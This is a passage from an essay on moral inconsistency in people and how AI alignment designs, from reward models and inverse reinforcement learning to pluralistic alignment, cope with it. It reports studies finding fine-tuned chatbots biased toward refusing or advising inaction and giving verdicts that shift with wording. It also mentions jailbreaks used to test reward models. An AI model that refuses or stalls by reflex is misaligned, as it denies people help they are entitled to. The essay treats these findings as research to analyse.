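Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people decide what to do in a dilemma and then read reasons supporting their choice, opposing it, or both. Reasons against it made people slightly more likely to change their minds, but most people kept their first decision whatever they read. They also thought the reasons on their own side were better. This doesn't prove that reasons had no part in the first decision, since people may already have thought of the arguments they read.

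An exercise can change people's moral judgments more than a list of reasons can. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people to imagine that they were equally likely to be any of the six people in the footbridge case, where pushing one man off a bridge would save five others. Rawls called this kind of ignorance about one's own position a veil of ignorance. A person behind the veil has a five-in-six chance of surviving if someone pushes the man and a one-in-six chance otherwise. People who had done the exercise were more likely to approve of the push in the ordinary version of the case. They had applied their conclusion from one question to another, as someone who cares about consistency should. But the exercise is based only on the chance of survival, so someone who thinks the man has a right not to be pushed could reasonably ignore it.

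PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which people who thought about reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, so reflection doesn't always lead people to favour the greater good. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about.

University courses give arguments more time to change people's views. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) followed 137 Princeton students through an introductory moral philosophy course and compared them with 62 students who weren't taking it. On a seven-point scale, the philosophy students' views on issues such as abortion, eating meat and the death penalty changed by about a quarter of a point more than the other students' views did. Students who came to rely less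 on intuition changed their views more, while those who came to rely more on deliberation mainly became more confident.

This suggests that arguments change people's minds by making them doubt their intuitions. But the students rated their own reliance on intuition, and those who had just changed their minds may have concluded that their old view was only a feeling. The students had also chosen to take the course.

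The best evidence that an argument can change behaviour comes from a 2020 experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to read and discuss an article about either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. In campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. The researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching made the difference, since students could also watch a video and may have influenced one another in discussion.

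### Revision and rationalization

A person who notices a contradiction in their beliefs still has to decide which belief to give up. May discusses Americans who opposed homosexuality and then learned that someone they loved was gay. Many gave up the principle rather than reject the person, and May thinks this kind of reasoning about consistency helps explain why attitudes changed so quickly across age groups and religions. Affection probably influenced which belief they gave up.

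Suppose Ana eats pork but objects to eating dog because dogs suffer. If a friend reminds her that pigs suffer too, she could give up pork, accept that other people eat dog, or decide that her real objection was always that dogs are our companions. Any of these changes would make her views consistent. The third is suspicious because it lets her keep both her objection and her diet, but it may be sincere, since people often misdescribe their reasons at first.

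Her friend could find out by asking about cases she hasn't considered. If companionship is really her principle, she should object to eating a family's pet pig and mind much less about eating a wild dog that has never lived with people. If she objects just as strongly to eating the dog and adds another exception, she is adjusting the principle to keep her verdict. It would also be a bad sign if her acceptance of the principle depended on which case she heard first, as acceptance of the doctrine of double effect did for some of the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied.

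It is hard to argue that the students who bought less meat were rationalizing, because rejecting the argument would have been easier than changing what they ate for lunch. The responses of the people who read about the surgeon are harder to interpret. Horne and colleagues could have asked them about other ways to save lives, such as diverting a trolley or shooting down a hijacked plane. If those judgments had also shifted, the participants would have been using the revised principle.

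In the Princeton course, changes of view don't seem to have spread far beyond the issues students discussed. Students discussed whether a woman has a right to control what happens in her body, a question that also bears on vaccine mandates. The course ran out of time to discuss vaccine mandates, and the students' views on them didn't change.

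## Designs that treat values as one consistent ranking

If we could predict Ana's views on related cases from one of her judgments about the body or about animals, an AI system could learn a few of her judgments and work out the rest. The usual way of teaching language models what people want relies on a simpler version of this idea, that people's choices between possible replies reflect a single ranking.

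### From comparisons to a reward model

Companies that make chatbots pay people, called raters, to compare two replies to the same question and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores any reply, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the choices. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater picks A is

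P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, which rises towards 100 percent as A's lead grows. This is the two-option case of a more general model, Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the model assumes people tend to choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes. People make mistakes more often when two options are close in value, as those in the kidney studies did.

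Suppose Ana asks a chatbot what to say to a groom about his dull speech. Reply A suggests praising its one good joke, reply B tells her to be frank, and reply C tells her to call it brilliant. Raters prefer A to B in 80 percent of comparisons and B to C in 67 percent. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0:

r(C) = 0, r(B) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, r(A) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08

Then e^r is 8 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so the formula gives 8/10 = 80 percent for A over B and 2/3 = 67 percent for B over C, as observed. It also predicts that 8/9 = 89 percent of raters will prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

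The prediction fails if the raters' choices run in a circle. Suppose most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and each pair has the same number of comparisons. No scores can reproduce this, so the computer looks for the ones that fit best, which are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C:

| Comparison | Raters who chose the first reply | Prediction from the best scores |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80% | 57% |
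| B or C | 80% | 57% |
| A or C | 40% | 63% |

The reward model ranks A above C even though most raters chose C, and nothing in the scores reveals the conflict.

A circle like this can arise even if every rater is consistent. Three raters might rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The scores that best fit these choices are equal for all three replies, as they would be if the raters had tossed coins.

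### What a single ranking makes possible

Comparing every pair in a set of a thousand replies takes 499,500 comparisons, but ranking the replies takes only a thousand scores. A reward model doesn't need a stored score for each reply, because it calculates scores from the text, so it can also score replies that nobody has rated. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize utility functions as a model of human values, but they grant that this compactness is useful. A bare list of comparisons would take far more space and give little guidance in a new situation.

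A ranking also lets a system count some answers as errors. If Ana chooses the gentler reply in 99 similar comparisons and the crueller one in the hundredth, the system can treat the last choice as a mistake. If it assumed no structure in her values, it would have to accept that she wanted the crueller reply that time.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, far more of people's present judgments would count as errors. An AI would work out what people would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly, and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. The proposal requires each person's reflection to reach fairly definite conclusions, and different people's conclusions to overlap. Freivogel's simulated thinkers usually reached different conclusions. If people are like them, such an AI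 would often have to hold back.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

People reveal some of their values through what they do, so researchers have also tried to learn from actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* describes inverse reinforcement learning (2024) as inferring an agent's preferences from its actions. A program might do this in four steps:

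1. It records what Ana does in each situation. This pattern is her policy.
2. It considers possible reward functions, which state how good each action would be for her in each situation.
3. For each reward function, it calculates what someone pursuing that reward would do.
4. It keeps the reward function that best predicts her actions.

Suppose Ana drives past the nearest supermarket every Saturday to reach another one. She may love the bread there, or she may wrongly believe the shop is cheaper. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can't recover both preferences and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions. They can more easily infer what someone believes when they know what that person wants, as with a player serving to win a game.

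Knowing Ana's beliefs still wouldn't determine her rewards. If she chooses among four shops, the program can observe how often she visits each. These four frequencies add up to 100 percent, so only three are independent, but the program has to find four rewards. Researchers therefore usually have to fix one reward in advance.

### Telling values from mistakes

Choosing a scale for the rewards is a small problem compared with deciding which of Ana's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a person's rewards into actions a planner. It includes all the person's biases and lapses. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

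p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, and many pairs of p and R produce it. Suppose Ana plans to run every morning but stays in bed:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be fit | Sensibly, except when a warm bed tempts her |
| Exactly what she does, including staying in bed | Perfectly |
| Nothing | The same way whatever she wanted |
| The opposite of everything she does | Always the worst option by her own standards |

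All four explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her for longer can't rule any of them out. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. An AI that picks the wrong reward function could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that whatever the AI does, its loss under at least one possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

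Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its rewards. Running any planner on its rewards produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair can be much shorter than a description of the policy. The last three explanations add almost nothing to that description. "She wants exactly what she does", for instance, takes one extra line. The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

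They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse. If we reverse all of Ana's values and also the way she pursues them, the two changes cancel out and her behavior stays the same. The reversed explanation is almost as simple, because the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

If we asked Ana, she would say that she wishes she got up earlier, and we would believe her because we assume that people's statements about themselves are often sincere. Her answer can't justify that assumption by itself, because it is also behaviour, and someone who always acted against her own wishes would lie about them too. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and think people must share some of them, since we often agree about who is being irrational. The structure view can't replace these assumptions, because reversing every preference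 in a perfectly consistent set of values produces another perfectly consistent set.

Researchers have since looked for workable assumptions. Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a system could learn people's biases along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that it would still need some limit on the possible biases. They favour resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and memory. A system could then infer someone's goal from a failed plan, and give more weight to decisions the person had thought about for longer. This rules out an Ana who always tries to fail. But Armstrong and Mindermann had already warned that redefining biases as good uses of limited thinking would be extremely difficult in practice. It is also doubtful that everything people do wrong comes from a lack of time.

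It is also difficult to infer the values of people who are still learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents whose average loss from not knowing the best action shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can learn only which action such an agent prefers in each situation, not how it ranks the others. If the agent instead makes the random mistakes that Boltzmann rationality describes, the observer can estimate the rewards, more accurately for situations the agent visits often. How much we can learn about someone's values therefore depends on how we assume they make mistakes.

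### Raters without preferences

These methods all assume that people have preferences to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that this is true of many ratings, partly because of Converse's work on survey answers. They sort ratings into four types and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which some people rated the same exchange with a chatbot more than once. In 44 cases, a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100:

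| Type | What is behind the rating | One rater's scores | Cases | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for greeting someone who wrote "Hello" | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
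| Measurement artifact | A fault in the task or a careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 | Train on it |

We can't conclude that only one rating in 44 is genuine, because the researchers had selected inconsistent ratings. They also inferred the type partly from the subject, counting the greeting as a non-attitude because it gives people so little to have a preference about.

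In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The requests in each of three pairs differed only in wording, yet the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a nearly identical request.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's summary mistakenly describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering. If the two halves contributed the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

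The consistent raters may not have been better judges of harm. Someone who gives nearly every request a score close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Removing inconsistent raters may also remove more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves reward models. They also point out that consistency can hide a misunderstanding. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both would pass a test of consistency.

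### Moral inconsistency in language models

Language models learn first from human text and then, in fine-tuning, from ratings and examples of good replies. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people and found that the models favoured inaction more. One example of such a dilemma, given in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, is whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. In dilemmas of this kind, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or carrying on as before. The models chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99 percent of the time when it meant carrying on.

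Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they could advise against both quitting and staying. For everyday dilemmas from Reddit, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

These biases probably didn't come from human text. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that they were strong in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but absent from both the version without fine-tuning and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Raters judging replies one at a time may have preferred cautious ones without noticing that they contradicted each other. A reward model trained on separate comparisons wouldn't detect the contradictions either. But fine-tuning also reflects what the company wants, so the differences between versions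 don't show that raters caused the biases.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit post, in which people ask whether they behaved badly. They made small edits, such as changing the weather, or retold the story from another point of view. In a smaller sample, they asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed:

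| Model | Same text again | Small edits | Another point of view | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% |

Small edits changed verdicts little more than repetition alone would, but changing the point of view clearly mattered. Some of that effect may be reasonable, since a person who asks "Was I wrong?" shows a willingness to accept blame that a neutral account leaves out. A verdict that depends on whether the explanation comes first is harder to justify.

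Newer models have similar problems. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each, a user asked for advice and gave one reason for an action and one against it. Reversing the order of the reasons changed the models' advice in 13 to 22 percent of cases, and splitting them across two messages changed it in 10 to 24 percent. Some of these changes may be random, but when the reasons came in separate messages, the models also tended to favour the last one. Remarks about the weather had no effect. When users said what they thought they should do, the GPT and Gemini models moved slightly towards that view, by at most 6.5 percent of the scale on average, while Claude didn't move significantly.

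A model's answer can change without a change in its moral judgment. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem. It answered yes 14 percent of the time to "Should I pull the lever?" and 99 percent of the time when asked whether pulling it is morally permissible. Under the first wording, 69 percent of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, so the wording mainly affected whether it took a position. The two questions also differ in meaning, since we can think an act is permissible without recommending it.

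The footbridge results are harder to explain this way. When Himmelreich described the case instead of only naming it, o3-mini's approval of the push rose from 2 to 71 percent and o3's from 5 to 43 percent, though both had often refused to answer before. GPT-4o never approved of the push under any wording. Its yes answers to the trolley question fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days, even though the wording stayed the same. A company can alter the software around a model without changing the model's name, so a test of stability may be comparing two different systems.

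Models can also resemble people whose moral judgments don't follow from the reasons they give. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that when GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged stories from moral dumbfounding research, they rated acts as more or less wrong according to how bothersome the acts seemed rather than how harmful. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped when asked to arrange them.

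### When averaging works

Defenders of reward models can accept that individual ratings are unreliable. Suppose each rater picks the better of two replies 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority of 101 raters will pick it about 98 percent of the time. If half of all ratings are random guesses and 80 percent of the rest favour reply A, A still wins 65 percent of comparisons, so the reward model will underestimate A's lead but rank it first.

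Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this defence. Someone who picks option A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be sensible. Engineers can also estimate how reliable each rater is and give the careless ones less weight.

But averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. Suppose the wording affects everyone the same way, so each rater picks the better reply only 45 percent of the time. A majority vote of 101 raters is then right about 16 percent of the time, and a vote of 1,001 less than 0.1 percent of the time, so more data makes the wrong answer look more certain. Averaging also does little when only a few people rate each reply, or when raters have firm but opposite values, a problem that pluralistic methods try to solve.

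Designers can turn some shared errors into random ones. If raters favour whichever reply they see first, showing each reply first half the time cancels the effect. No mix of wordings is neutral in the same way. In the disease problem, 72 percent chose the sure programme when the question mentioned lives saved, and 22 percent chose it when the question mentioned deaths. If half the questions use each wording, the sure programme gets 47 percent and loses. If two-thirds mention lives saved, it gets 55 percent and wins, although nobody's values have changed.

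## Designs that treat values as plural, contextual or unfinished

Since no mix of wordings is neutral, a designer might stop looking for the single score that best fits everyone's answers. Some designs record how much people's answers differ, while others replace preferences with rules, reasons or a vote. Most fit the accident view, though a pluralist who believes in several orderly values could accept them too.

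### Reward models that keep the spread of opinion

Raters' choices often depend on information the reward model doesn't have, such as who the rater was or how they understood the instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay.

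Suppose 80 percent of the users are richer. Reading about the grant costs each of them 1 point of benefit, while each poorer student gains 10. The average benefit is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

Mentioning the grant therefore does more good than leaving it out, but 80 percent of comparisons favour leaving it out, and an ordinary reward model learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of replies equally often, such a model ranks replies by the average share of comparisons they win, a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how much the rater cares. Raters can also manipulate the Borda count. Someone who likes A best, B second and C least can help A by claiming to prefer C to B.

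Their alternative gives each reply a range of scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater picks A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Training adjusts both μ and σ to fit the raters' choices, so σ should be large when raters disagree about a reply for reasons the text doesn't reveal.

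The researchers tested this on a dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The model had no information about which standard a rater had used. The text of the replies accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness comparisons, and 77 percent when it learned only from harmlessness comparisons. When it learned from both, the figure fell to 53 percent, a sign that the data mixed two standards.

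They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one:

| Reward model trained on both kinds of comparison | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful reply on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One score per reply | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32% | 66% |
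| Range of scores, judged by a value near the bottom | 13% | 66% |

The range helped only when the researchers used it to be cautious. But caution would make the college chatbot worse. The lowest score for mentioning the grant is −1 and leaving it out scores 0, so a cautious system would leave it out too. A designer who knows that people disagree still has to decide whose objection should count.

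### Pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a system could handle disagreement. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. The examples in the table are about whether a city should have more car-free streets, and come from a survey of this research, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026).

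| Kind of pluralism | What the chatbot does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable view: many more such streets, more with exemptions, or no change | Makes a poorly supported view look as good as a well supported one |
| Steerable | Answers from a given perspective, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first | Reduces a group to a stereotype |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as people do, perhaps 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time | Repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity |

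Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard training may make models' answers less like the spread of opinion in a population.

Researchers have since built systems of each kind. For Overton pluralism, Shangbin Feng and colleagues combined a general model with several smaller ones, each trained on one community's views, and used another model to summarize the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to present several views by itself.

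A chatbot that presents a wide range of views may still misrepresent what people think. If people hold five views on a question and a chatbot presents eight, including four of those five, it covers 80 percent of the real views, but half of what it presents is invented. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both. They also show that a model can match a population perfectly overall and still be wrong about the groups within it. In their example, two groups of equal size choose option A 80 and 20 percent of the time, and a model predicts 20 and 80. Its prediction for the whole population, 50 percent, is right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

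For steerable models, they suggest including questions that different groups answer the same way. If a model attributes different opinions to older and younger people on such a question, it is showing a difference that doesn't exist. Of the 70 works in their survey, only 29 specified both a form of pluralism and a real population to check it against, and only four of those tested whether a model covered the range of views people hold.

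A model may give the right answers while relying on different values from those its designers intended. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organizations, found that in one field, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organization's. Two such models could give very different answers in a new situation.

### Negotiated norms and recorded reasons

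Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role instead of treating preferences as the target, much as we expect a pharmacist to check a prescription even if the customer is in a hurry. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards. They would need to agree only about the system's job, which is much easier than agreeing about ethics. Two people could agree that a chatbot shouldn't deceive its users, even if one cares about honesty for its own sake and the other only about its consequences.

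Bargaining suits the accident view, because people can strike a bargain even if their values form no system. But the result depends on how badly each person needs an agreement, which was also a problem for Levine and colleagues' theory. It also depends on who takes part, and people who aren't born yet can't negotiate.

Companies also write down the values they want their models to have. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic trains a model on written principles, and in the Model Spec, OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) cite both as examples in *Full-Stack Alignment* and object that prose doesn't specify how the values relate to each other. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers.

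A company that relies on a list of principles assumes the model will weigh them sensibly in each case. This is close to Ross's view of duties, and it doesn't require the principles to follow from one another. The assumption is most open to objection when the list is short, since a longer one can include reasons, priorities and examples.

Edelman and colleagues want systems to record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values. They call such records thick models of value. A preference ranking can show that Ana puts honesty above tact, but a thick model could add that she cares about honesty because it lets people trust each other. Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. In one of its questions, people consider how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion:

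1. A language model interviews each person about what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people who wanted to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether the girl could talk to mentors with more experience of life.
2. People judge whether someone would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another in that situation.
3. A program combines the judgments into a network and finds the values that people considered wisest.

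In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it only shows that people accepted the outcome. People with opposite views on abortion can all want the girl to have good mentors, so the interview may have found common ground by moving away from what they disagree about. Someone who believes that abortion is murder probably still believes it afterwards. The result also doesn't show whether the recorded values predict people's judgments on other questions, as they should if those judgments follow from the values. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

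### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target, because some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor. They are also unsure which moral theory is right, so they would give power to a group of AI systems with different outlooks and let the group act only when most or all members agree.

Dale and Saad suggest a small test. Researchers would train three copies of GPT-4, one to reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would then show all three invented evidence that our belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected with any moral truth. Finally, the three would vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. One vote against would prevent the killing. Dale and Saad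 report no results, and say that a unanimous vote to kill would show only that this version was unsafe.

The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each would wrongly approve a harmful act one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would approve it one time in a thousand. But copies of the same model share nearly all their training. If they always made the same mistakes, all three would still approve it one time in ten, and the parliament would be no safer than a single member.

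Requiring agreement also blocks some good decisions. If three members each independently approve a good act nine times in ten, all three will approve it only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). Dale and Saad accept this because they think the worst disasters come from acting, but they recognize that doing nothing can be just as dangerous on a motorway or in combat.

### Values as learned habits or evolved preferences

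Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain where human values come from. They think the brain begins with a few crude sources of reward, such as the taste of sugar, and learns most of the rest. When an action leads to a reward, the brain becomes more likely to repeat it in similar situations. In their view, an adult's values are the many influences that build up this way, each active only in some situations.

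For example, Ana may have learned to comfort people because hugs felt good, and to argue because she enjoyed winning debates at school. If a friend complains about her brother, both influences are active, and a small change in the situation could determine whether Ana consoles her or takes the brother's side. A designer who accepts the theory would record the situation along with each answer, and wouldn't expect Ana to behave the same way in a meeting as at a funeral.

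The theory resembles McHugh and colleagues' idea that people learn to sort acts into right and wrong through repetition. Genetic evidence poses a difficulty for the theory. Studies of twins and other relatives suggest that genetic differences account for about 40 percent of the differences in people's political values, while growing up in the same household often matters surprisingly little. This counts against the view that people learn nearly all their values from experience, but not against the idea that values are learned and depend on context. Genes could influence political opinions without specifying them. For example, they could make one child more fearful than another, and the two could then learn different values from the same parents.

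By contrast, a 2026 proposal defines human values as the preferences that people evolved to have, from a liking for flowers to a sense of fairness, and would have AI systems use evolutionary psychology to help identify them. These preferences rank only some outcomes. If people evolved to prefer A to B but have no evolved preference about C, three of the six possible rankings are acceptable (ABC, ACB and CAB), and each society could choose among them. Nearly everyone would object to human extinction, so an AI system could prioritize preventing it without waiting for philosophers to agree.

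The main problem is that people also evolved to favour their own group and to seek power over others. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the ability to question our impulses evolved too, so a system should consider what people would want after reflection. But reflection may lead people to different conclusions, which is also a difficulty for coherent extrapolated volition. Evolution also can't explain why Australians became so much more accepting of divorce in forty years, so a system that learned only evolved preferences would miss many of the values people argue about.

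### Prejudice, new cases and noise

A system that faithfully copies people's opinions will also copy their prejudices. If 20 percent of a town thinks foreigners should wait longer for a kidney, a distributional model will give that answer one time in five. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting such a model to reasonable answers. But in their scheme an answer can count as reasonable because a significant part of the population agrees with it, so the model could still express a common prejudice unless somebody added a rule against it.

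Wu and Bodhwani distinguish describing what people believe from deciding how to act on it. A polling tool should report the prejudice against foreigners, while a hospital's system can ignore it. Defenders of pluralistic designs can add that using a single ranking gives no protection, as the Pell Grant example shows. An average hides who holds a view, while a record of the differences at least lets someone object.

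New situations are harder for these designs. Suppose a father asks a chatbot to read to their daughter in his dead wife's voice. A distributional model has no survey to copy, an Overton model can list views without choosing one, and a parliament whose members disagree will do nothing. Edelman and colleagues answer that reasons carry over to new cases. If Ana values honesty because it lets people trust each other, a system can assess whether the imitation would damage the daughter's trust in her father.

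This answer works only if Ana's judgments follow from her reasons. If she invented the reason after making up her mind, as Haidt thinks people often do, the reason won't predict what she thinks about the voice. So the answer depends on part of the structure view being true, and it helps less if more of the accident view is true.

Noise can also be mistaken for diversity. Two people who toss coins and two people with firm, opposite opinions both produce a 50–50 split. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method can't distinguish the two cases, because it combines everyone's choices anonymously and treats momentary errors as another kind of hidden context. Asking each person the same question ten times would show the difference.

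However, repetition doesn't show whether a change of mind should count. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, some people came to rely on one feature of the kidney patients. A system should ignore their later answers if they were just tired, but trust those answers more if they were working out what they thought. Engineers have methods for both cases, such as filtering out random choices or giving extra weight to recent ones, but they have to know which case they are dealing with. Keswani and colleagues therefore want to collect people's reasons as well as their choices, though this will help only with people who know what their reasons are.

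### One conflict, three designs

Suppose that over several months a system asks Ana about the disease that threatens 600 people, ten times in terms of lives saved and ten times in terms of deaths. She chooses the sure programme nine times with the first wording and three times with the second. Then a real outbreak begins, and the system has to recommend a programme on her behalf.

One design averages Ana's answers. She chose the sure programme in 12 of the 20 cases, so the system recommends it. Averaging gives a definite answer and cancels out occasional slips. But Ana strongly favours the programme under one wording and opposes it under the other, so the 60 percent average doesn't describe her answers under either wording, and it would change with the mix of wordings. This design would be best if her answers varied as much within each wording as between the two. That might happen if the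 wording made no difference and she found the choice close, like the hard pairs in the kidney studies.

Another design stores both patterns with their contexts. It predicts that Ana will choose the sure programme when she reads about lives saved and the risky one when she reads about deaths. It would have been right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 12 for a system that always predicted the sure programme. But someone has to choose how to describe the outbreak to the system, and an official could use that choice to get the programme they wanted.

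Two findings would favour storing Ana's two answers separately. If David Mandel is right that people read the numbers as minimums, the two wordings describe different facts and Ana hasn't contradicted herself. If Knobe is right that each wording produces its own stable intuition, the stored patterns will keep predicting her answers. But this design doesn't account for the third intuition Knobe describes, that the wording shouldn't matter.

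The third design shows Ana both descriptions together, explains that they refer to the same outcomes, and asks what she wants. Keswani and colleagues suggest something similar for people who weigh many considerations and keep changing their answers. Ana could correct a misunderstanding, give a reason for one of the choices, or say that she is torn. Participants in *Fallible but improvable* resolved about half of their inconsistencies when they saw both cases together, so the system would often get a clear answer. It would need another method for many of the remaining conflicts.

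Asking risks creating the preference it is supposed to find. Ana might settle on whichever programme looked better in the first description she read and then defend it, or she might choose the one the system seems to favour. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which working with AI changed people's confidence in themselves and how they communicate, so a conversation with an AI may change their values too.

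Researchers could test this by varying which description comes first, asking again a month later, and asking about a related case, such as rescuing passengers from a sinking ferry. The third design would be the best of the three if people's new answers didn't depend on the order, lasted the month and agreed with their answers about the ferry. If the new answers failed these tests, Ana's new choice would be no better a guide than her average, although it would look more considered.

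During an outbreak there may be no time to ask, so the system would have to raise the conflict with her beforehand. If she understood the conflict and still gave both answers, the system would need another way to decide, such as a vote among the people at risk.
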